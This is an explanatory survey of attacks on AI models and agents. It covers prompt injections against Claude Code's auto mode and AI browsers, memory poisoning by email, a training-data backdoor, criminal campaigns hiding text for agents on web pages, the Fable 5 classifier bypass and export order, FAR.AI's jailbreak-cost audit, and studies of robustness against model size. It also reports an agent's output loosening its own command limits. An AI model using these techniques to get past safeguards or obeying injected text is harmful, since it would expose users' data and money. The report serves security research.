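Rehberger's sample was also small. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three, three and four successes in five runs each. Ten successes in fifteen runs are compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 88%, if the versions are similar enough to combine. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. They show that the 0% result doesn't extend to an attacker who studies the target, but they don't contradict it, because his attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios.

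Willison (2026) points out in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A classifier without information about the agent's reason can label stopping a running program as destructive. Willison later agreed with a reader who called the method a "confused environment" attack. It is an adversarial input, but not a prompt injection by the usual definition, because Claude followed no hidden order.

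It is also unclear whether a careful person would have done better. The programming language behavior that Rehberger exploited is decades old, and a competent programmer in a hurry might have run the same command in the same folder. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a failure specific to AI than a model getting 2 + 2 wrong. However, a person who only wanted a summary might well have given up at the first obstacle. Claude's skill at finding another way to finish a task is part of why the attack worked.

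Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him that auto mode was working as designed. By his account, quoted in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the company offers auto mode to save users time and doesn't promise that its classifier will catch every attack. Anthropic regards operating-system isolation and network controls as the real protection. Within a week it released updates that narrowed what auto mode approves on its own, but it is unclear from the release notes Crosley examined whether these would have stopped Rehberger's attack. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps too.

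Similar demonstrations suggest that the problem extends beyond one trick or one company. In July, researchers at 0din, a Mozilla security programme, got Claude Code to give an attacker control of a computer while it was trying to fix an error. Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, reports that the project Claude was working on contained no malicious code and that the attacker supplied it from elsewhere. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, attacked both Claude Code's auto mode and the automatic review mode of OpenAI's Codex. Its researchers spread injections through a software library's source code to target agents that were checking the library for security problems.

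### Four findings from July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes several findings from the month before auto mode became the default. None involved a known loss to a user.

| Target | Finding | What failed | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, an assistant inside the browser | Another browser extension could fake a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks, such as reading Gmail | The software didn't check that the click was real | Demonstration |
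| A personal agent with long-term memory | One email planted a false memory in more than half of cases, and the agent didn't tell the user | The model saved an outsider's instructions, and the software let it | Demonstration on an inbox the researchers had set up |
| A free open-weight model | Ten doctored training examples made it write code with a hidden security hole | The model's weights | Demonstration, costing under £75 |
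| Connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail | 931 of 2,517 connectors changed within six weeks, and many gained new powers | Users' approvals could go out of date | Measurement, with no attack |

The Next Web concludes that the models behaved properly in all four cases and that the security failures were in the systems around them. This is true of Claude for Chrome, where a forged click would have worked however intelligent the model was. The conclusion doesn't fit the false memories, because the agent read a stranger's email and saved the instructions in it for later conversations. Nor does it fit the doctored model, which was itself the source of the danger, although that was an attack on training and not an adversarial input in the usual sense.

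The history of the Chrome flaw resembles that of many ordinary software bugs. Anthropic had responded to a related flaw in May by limiting other extensions to a fixed set of tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), a gap remained eight versions later. TechRadar reports a severity of 7.7 out of 10 under default settings and 9.6 if the user lets the assistant act without asking. The score is lower by default because the user must click a box before the task runs. Anthropic's figures on permission requests in Claude Code suggest that many users would click it without thinking.

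Researchers have also demonstrated comparable weaknesses in other products. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports a test in which researchers could trick four of seven AI browsers into giving up personal data. In a September demonstration, researchers used a single extension to hijack AI features in five products, including Chrome, Edge and Claude (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026).

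### Attempts by criminals

Criminals have also begun to put injections on real web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers raised their sites' search rankings and hid text for AI agents in parts of the page that people don't see.

One site posed as the documentation for a programming library. Its hidden text told agents that fixing an error required buying a $3 licence key, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The site was also meant to cheat human programmers. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included text telling agents to treat it as genuine.

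Zscaler ran its own agent on 26 models and sent it to both sites. Four models made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted information about the real one. A person who didn't know the real address could make the same mistake.

The campaigns were real attempts, but the payments took place in Zscaler's test environment, and Mascellino reports no victims. Unlike contests, the findings show that some of the content agents encounter is hostile, but they don't show how much. More campaigns may follow, since Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

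At least one attacker has succeeded in compromising a product. Crosley mentions a case in which someone opened an issue (a public report of a problem) on the code-sharing site GitHub and got malware into the next release of Cline, an AI programming assistant.

### Limiting the agent or repairing the model

Some security specialists see these cases as software flaws that good design can contain by limiting what an agent can do. EchoLeak is good evidence for this view, because a stricter rule about outside links would have stopped the data from leaking without any improvement to the model. A limit on network connections would also have interrupted Rehberger's attack, even if nothing had detected it, because the malicious code had to fetch the rest of itself from the internet.

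Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, traces the flaw to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents an injected instruction from stealing the data in this way. Meta turned this into a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of the three per session without human approval. OpenAI added a lockdown mode to ChatGPT in June 2026 to defend against the same kind of attack.

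Other specialists locate the flaw in the models, which cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C contrasts prompt injection with attacks that smuggle commands into a database, which programmers can prevent completely. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream.

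The guidance describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Developers can repair an ordinary program with this flaw, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and the damage.

The best evidence that the choice of model affects whether attacks succeed comes from tests in which only the model changes. Zscaler tested 26 models in the same agent with the same hidden text, and 22 didn't pay. Trajectory Labs gave Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol the same browser tools, and with no permission checks the attacks succeeded about 200 times as often on GPT-5.6 Sol as on Claude. The two ran in different programming agents, so the model may not explain the whole gap. *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, which Rehberger published on Embrace The Red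 in April, reports that newer models are "a lot harder to attack", but an image generated by ChatGPT still got Opus 4.7 to save false memories. Developers can evidently make models more robust, but nobody has made one that a determined attacker can't mislead.

The official guidance agrees that the fault lies in the model and recommends addressing it through the design of the surrounding system. Developers should assume that an attacker can take control of the model and use fixed rules, enforced by ordinary software, to limit what it can then do. For example, a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party, so an agent reading a stranger's email would lose access to any tool the stranger shouldn't use. The guidance cautions against relying on filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always reword an attack, and on products that claim to stop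 prompt injection. It advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Design rules have also failed to stop some attacks. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher who contributes to the software-security organisation OWASP, called the lethal trifecta and the rule of two helpful but incomplete, because some attacks work with only two of the three conditions present. Fogel also said that lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier, since the agent already had permission for everything the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the limits meant to contain it.

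Strict limits also remove much of what makes an agent useful. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Crosley quotes, argues that isolation is only a small part of the solution for agents that need outside information, because something still has to judge what passes in and out. An assistant that answers customers' emails must read messages from strangers and send them information. Software can restrict it to the records of the customer who wrote, but if that customer asks for a refund and invents a reason, the assistant has to judge whether to believe the reason. Companies could have protected themselves from EchoLeak by setting Copilot to ignore outside email, but then it couldn't have answered questions about customers' emails.

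## A suspended flagship model and an audit of four rivals

EchoLeak would have harmed the assistant's users, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A company that sells a powerful model therefore has to protect it against its own customers. Anthropic tried to do this with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after researchers had reported a way past the model's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users. In July, FAR.AI tested Fable 5 and three rival models and estimated the cost of breaking each model's safeguards.

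Fable 5 was among the most capable models on sale, and the label "sub-human" only partly fit it. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that it completed 16.1% of projects to a professional standard in a test of real remote work. That was about twice the next-best model's share, but Fable 5 still fell short on most of the projects.

### Classifiers and a weaker substitute

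Because jailbreaks can get past refusal training, Anthropic adds classifiers that check both the user's requests and the model's answers. An attacker then needs an input that passes the classifiers, makes the model comply, and produces an answer that also passes.

Anthropic introduced this design in early 2025, in *Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the system should allow and block. They had a language model use the list to write many example conversations, then trained the classifiers on these. If a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the list and generate new examples.

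A prototype defense was tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024 but clearly sub-human. For a prize of up to $15,000, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to make the model answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

A revised version was much less strict. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Its refusal rate on ordinary requests was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unprotected model's, and it used 23.7% more computation. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind through eight levels of questions. Participants sent over 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that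 works for most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000. Researchers have since published more successful attacks on such classifiers.

SecurityWeek reports that requests to Fable 5 in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology automatically go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. False alarms therefore do less harm, because a user with an innocent question may still get an answer. Redwood's story filter could tolerate false alarms for a similar reason.

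Anthropic used this freedom to make the classifiers very strict. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The margin was much wider than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary may therefore reach only material that would do little harm.

Such a boundary is hard to draw in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The classifiers should block malware and other work that mainly helps attackers. They should also block work such as writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, even though security professionals do this legitimately every day. They should allow debugging and the repair of known flaws. The fourth category falls between what is blocked and what is allowed. It covers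 searching for flaws that other widely available models can also find, and the classifiers block much of this as part of the safety margin.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public. Because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, Anthropic considered it too dangerous to sell openly and limited it to a small number of trusted organisations, for defensive work in a programme called Project Glasswing.

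Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the restrictions. Amazon researchers also reported a bypass. Anthropic received a government order about both models on 12 June.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The order covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown calls this extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

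Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. This explains why the government feared misuse, but not what was wrong with the safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that the concern arose from a jailbreak, but had received only verbal evidence.

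Accounts differ on which jailbreak prompted the order. Anthropic later named Amazon's report. 0DIN (2026), the Mozilla security programme, instead blamed the attention Pliny's jailbreak had attracted. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions both Amazon and another researcher. According to the article, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

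The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, it approved the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter from Lutnick quoted by Fortune (2026). On 30 June, it lifted the restrictions on both models. "The controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn," Lutnick wrote (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

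In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Center for AI Safety adds that Anthropic would work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other government agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

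### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advises the Commerce Department, read the research paper after Anthropic gave her a copy. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when asked. The researchers turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

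Moussouris argued that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. She concluded that nobody could meaningfully remove the behaviour, and that trying to would only make the model worse for defenders. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

Anthropic tested whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do this too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

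If these results are right, the outputs in the report gave no reason to treat Fable 5 differently from models already on sale. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted the suspension lifted. The results also apply only to the flaws in the report, which people had already found or planted. A stronger model's advantage would show in finding flaws that nobody knows about. Ruling out such an advantage would require using the same bypass on code with flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe such a test.

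Whether the incident counts as a jailbreak depends on the rule Fable 5 was supposed to follow. It refused the direct request but complied with a reworded one, so the rewording defeated a safeguard. However, that safeguard was part of the safety margin, where Anthropic deliberately blocks harmless work. The incident shows that the classifiers were easy to get around within that margin, but gives little information about how well they block access to the most dangerous capabilities.

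Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although Moussouris had thought the behaviour couldn't be fixed. She was right about the drawback, because the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extremely strong.

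### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

The security industry has a standard scale for rating software flaws, which gave EchoLeak its 9.3 out of 10. No such scale existed for jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed one after the suspension and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
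- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker obtain the method?

The total determines a level from 0 (information only) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. Reviewers may raise the result if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools is level 0, whatever its other scores.

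Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak and output would rate level 0. By this standard, Amazon's report would presumably also rate level 0, provided Anthropic's tests of weaker models were correct.

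The capability question makes sense for estimating harm, but it doesn't measure robustness. A model could comply with every forbidden request and still score zero if another model would do the same. The rating for one company's jailbreak therefore depends on how well other companies protect their models, and FAR.AI set out to measure that protection.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. These were the companies' flagship models in July 2026, and "sub-human" was only partly true of the strongest of them. The test used 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half of each set asked for specific technical information, and the other half were more general but openly harmful.

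The researchers collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and wrote their own versions. Each attack combined one main technique with several optional ones, such as an invented persona or an encoding. The researchers generated 1,000 of the over 100 million possible combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500 by hand.

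Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they eliminated the weak ones in stages:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests, and counted one as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

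The table shows the results, along with a test in which the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost to find one at random | Plain requests answered at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 | 1 |
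| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 | 0 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok, although the expert hadn't designed them for any particular model. Random and expert-chosen attacks tended to succeed in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

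When given plain requests, Gemini looked almost as secure as the two models that resisted every attack. It answered only one of the 360 requests in ten tries, the same number as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the difference between them appeared only under attack.

Lack of understanding also explained few of the failures. When the researchers asked the models to label the 360 requests as harmful or harmless, Grok labelled 359 as harmful or blocked the question, and the other three did so for all of them. A model that can recognise a harmful request may not refuse it when an attacker presents it differently.

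The audit also gives some evidence about which layers of defense stopped the attacks. The provider's system blocked every plain request to Fable 5 before the model wrote anything. Gemini's system blocked nearly all biological requests but almost none in the other domains, and Grok's blocked most biological requests too. Biology was also the only domain in which neither Gemini nor Grok had a universal jailbreak. This suggests that classifiers in front of the model prevented universal jailbreaks. They can't be the whole explanation, however, because GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked fewer than 3% of plain chemical requests at that stage, and the model still had no universal jailbreak in chemistry.

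Measurement error may also partly explain the result in biology. Three automated checks determined whether an answer was harmful, and people reviewed the results for 600 answers. The checks misclassified only 2.3% of harmless answers as harmful, but they missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Across all domains, it would score about 76% and barely pass. The audit therefore probably undercounts universal jailbreaks.

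Newer models were not always harder to break. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology, where the expert's combinations had produced ten against Grok 4.3, but in every other domain it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Anthropic's models improved by a different measure. 0DIN reports that 130 attacks in its collection worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because the suspension cut the test short.

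### Cost to break as a measure

An attack success rate says little about how much work an attacker has to do. FAR.AI's alternative is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which is roughly

price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

Random search found a universal jailbreak for Grok about once in 16 combinations, and for Gemini about once in 56. The $58 and $278 figures are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. By the same measure, a Grok jailbreak for cyberattacks cost only $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results.

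An average over many successes can mislead if most of them are variations on one idea. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and it is harder to find one of ten near-copies than one of ten unrelated jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries combinations in random order, stops at the first confirmed success and benefits less from near-copies. This raised the cost to between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and to between $307 and $581 for Gemini, excluding biology.

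These figures assume that the attacker screens out weak combinations cheaply. Without screening, Gemini's cost in the cyber domain rises to $6,200, nearly half of the lower limit for Fable 5. The models ranked in the same order under every assumption the researchers tried, but the gap between them varied widely. All the figures also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

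For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, there were no successes to divide by. Timm and colleagues instead worked out how common universal jailbreaks could be without any turning up. Let u be the share of all possible combinations that are universal jailbreaks. The chance that n random combinations include none is

(1 − u)^n

The largest u that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − u) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small u, ln(1 − u) is very close to −u, so

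u ≈ 3/n

With no successes in 1,000 combinations, the upper limit on u is about 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try at least 1/0.003, or about 333, combinations on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives the lower limit of $14,200, which implies about $43 per combination.

This limit depends on the size of the test as well as on the model. If the researchers had tried 10,000 combinations without success, the limit would have been ten times as high, but the model would have been no more secure. Grok and Gemini have the same limit of $14,200 in biology. The figure therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also a limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. It applies only to random combinations of the 67 techniques.

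### Attacks outside the audit

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which use a model's replies to search for a better attack, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. Nasr and colleagues had shown that such attacks can make a large difference. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, and describe their standard as a minimum that doesn't guarantee security. They also didn't test agents or check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

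In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran adaptive attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks. Five other models judged the answers, and Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of them agreed. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

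| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which revises its attack after each reply | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Fixed disguises almost never worked on the two models tested against them, which agrees with FAR.AI's results. TAP succeeded on about one request in twenty even against Fable 5, usually within one or two revisions. This doesn't contradict the audit, because an attack that works for one request is much weaker than a universal jailbreak. Franco's requests also covered subjects such as misinformation and bad financial advice, which Anthropic's strictest classifiers aren't designed to block.

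Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against TAP came mainly from declining to reply. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of TAP's attempts and Fable 5 to 56%. Among prompts that drew a reply, TAP succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), so the more capable model was hardly more robust once it answered. The single persuasive rewording, by contrast, succeeded on 3.1% of the prompts that Opus 4.8 answered and 0.7% of those that Fable 5 answered, so Fable 5 was better at resisting persuasion even when it replied.

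Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the easiest to break. Franco tested it later and with a newer attacking model, which may account for part of the difference, but the jump from 0.4% to 7.6% on persuasion is large enough that Fable 5.1 may well be less resistant than its predecessor.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the weakest model

The audit covered only models that users reach through the developer's own service, where the developer can add and update classifiers. An open-weight model has no such protection once someone has downloaded it. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open model, in May 2026. The model was less capable than the best closed models and still sub-human across the full range of intellectual work.

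The model refused every direct harmful request. Three simple attacks then succeeded on 98% to 100% of the requests in every domain, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The quickest attack, which took about 15 minutes of work, was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

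The researchers attacked DeepSeek's official service, which the company could still protect with filters. It can't add filters to copies on other people's computers, so a jailbreak for those copies will work indefinitely. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its July audit to write harmful requests and sample answers for its tests of the other models.

Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can therefore turn to Grok or DeepSeek. FAR.AI concludes that security across the industry depends heavily on the weakest of the leading models, which is true for help that all of them can give. If only the strongest model can give the help, its safeguards still matter, because jailbreaking a weaker model won't provide it. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If so, strong safeguards on a single model would keep its most dangerous abilities from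 attackers only until then.

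## Experiments that vary model size and thinking time

Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks that broke Grok 4.5, but the two models differ in size, training and filters, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Controlled experiments change one of these and hold the others fixed. They are also the most direct test of the hope that more capable models will be more robust. In its 2023 essay, FAR.AI suggested plotting robustness against model size, and a team there later did so.

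### Ten sizes of one model

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia, a family of ten open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All ten learned from the same text by the same procedure, so they differ mainly in size. The paper also tested the newer Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. All these models are well below human level.

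The researchers turned the models into classifiers for simple tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive or which of two words is longer. They also tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests. Each of the three attacks added a short string to the end of the input. The first used random tokens, the second used GCG, and the third, BEAST, built the string token by token without gradients. An attack counted as a success only if the model had answered correctly without it, so the results measure robustness rather than skill.

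Without defences, larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On word length, size made no difference. Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were also mixed.

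Chance also affects measured robustness. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, the first version of the study, Howe, Zajac and colleagues built classifiers from several snapshots of the same Pythia model, saved during the last tenth of its training. They also varied the random starting values of the classifier's final layer. These changes affected robustness at least as much as a tenfold change in size did. A difference in robustness between one small model and one large one may therefore be mostly due to chance.

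The Qwen2.5 chat models were the exception, since every increase in size made them more robust. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' safety training, which the classifiers had not received.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

The researchers then trained the classifiers on attacks. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacks to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. This is much better than Redwood's result, but the attacks were strings of tokens added to simple inputs, while Redwood's contractors could write anything.

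Larger models needed fewer examples to become as robust as smaller ones, but they needed more computing power because each training round used more of it. Size helped mainly by making a defence more effective. Even a small model with adversarial training was more robust than a large one without it.

Training on GCG strings protected models only against similar attacks. After this training, models of every size also resisted BEAST attacks. When the attacker placed the string 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their robustness, while some smaller ones hardly improved. When the string came at the start, the training did not reliably protect any model, though a person who had learned to ignore gibberish at the end of an email would presumably ignore it at the beginning too.

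### How to read the curves

Howe and colleagues plot attack success against the computing power that the attacker spends. Let p be the success rate and C the computing power. On their scales, the results lie close to a straight line:

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a × log₁₀(C) + b

The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so ten times as much computing power multiplies the odds by 10^a. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Ten times the computing power multiplies these odds by about 3.2, which raises the success rate to 26%, and another factor of ten raises it to 53%. If a is lower, the attacker gains less from extra computing power.

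The study expresses C as a share of the computation used to train the original model. Before adversarial training, an attack on a Pythia spam classifier that used a millionth of this amount succeeded half the time. After a small amount of adversarial training, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker would need at least 81 times as much computation to get back to 50%. A millionth of the training computation is about 1,500 times as much for the largest Pythia model as for the smallest.

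Another set of curves compares attack with defence. They show how much computing power A an attacker needs for a 2% success rate when the defender has spent D on adversarial training. A straight line on logarithmic scales means that

A = c × D^s

If s is 1, the attacker has to double their compute whenever the defender does. In the experiments s was below 1 for every model size, so attackers could keep up by increasing their compute by a smaller factor than the defender did. With s = 0.5, for example, if the defender uses 100 times as much compute, the attacker needs only ten times as much.

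However, larger models had higher curves, meaning that attacking them took more compute for a given amount of defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. That is a long extrapolation from models far smaller than commercial ones, and the defender did worse when the attack differed from the one used in training. The comparison is also incomplete, because A is the compute needed to attack one input, while D is spent once and protects every input.

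### Studies of released models

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, compared twelve models that companies had trained for use. Pal sent each one 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. The table shows how often some of these models, all of them sub-human, complied.

| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | Requests in templates |
|---|---|---|---|
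| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models were much harder to jailbreak. But jailbreak templates multiplied the odds of success by about 6 to 18 for all twelve models, and this effect differed only slightly between large and small ones. The larger models did better mainly because they complied with fewer requests made without a template. Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral don't fit the trend, although Phi's lead over models of similar size depends on how one scores incoherent answers.

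This experiment did not isolate the effect of size. Pal ran most of the small models in compressed form on a free cloud processor and accessed the large ones through commercial services with different settings. The judge also agreed less with a human checker on the models that failed most often.

Other studies find no steady trend. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma families were mid-sized, with 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found that the success rate of prompt injections rose with size among smaller models, then fell from 47.0% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 42.5% on a compressed 14-billion version. In *RIPA* (2026), which attacked language models that control robots, every type of injection always worked on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, while one with 8 billion resisted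 the most direct type. *RIPA* concludes only that size alone doesn't guarantee robustness, since the models also differed in training and provider.

### Seven models and three measures of success

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) shows how much such comparisons depend on the judge. Niloy and Rahaman ran 250 attack prompts on each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all well below human level. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. When partly harmful answers were counted as successes, the rank correlation between model size and attack success was −0.64, so larger models tended to be safer, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

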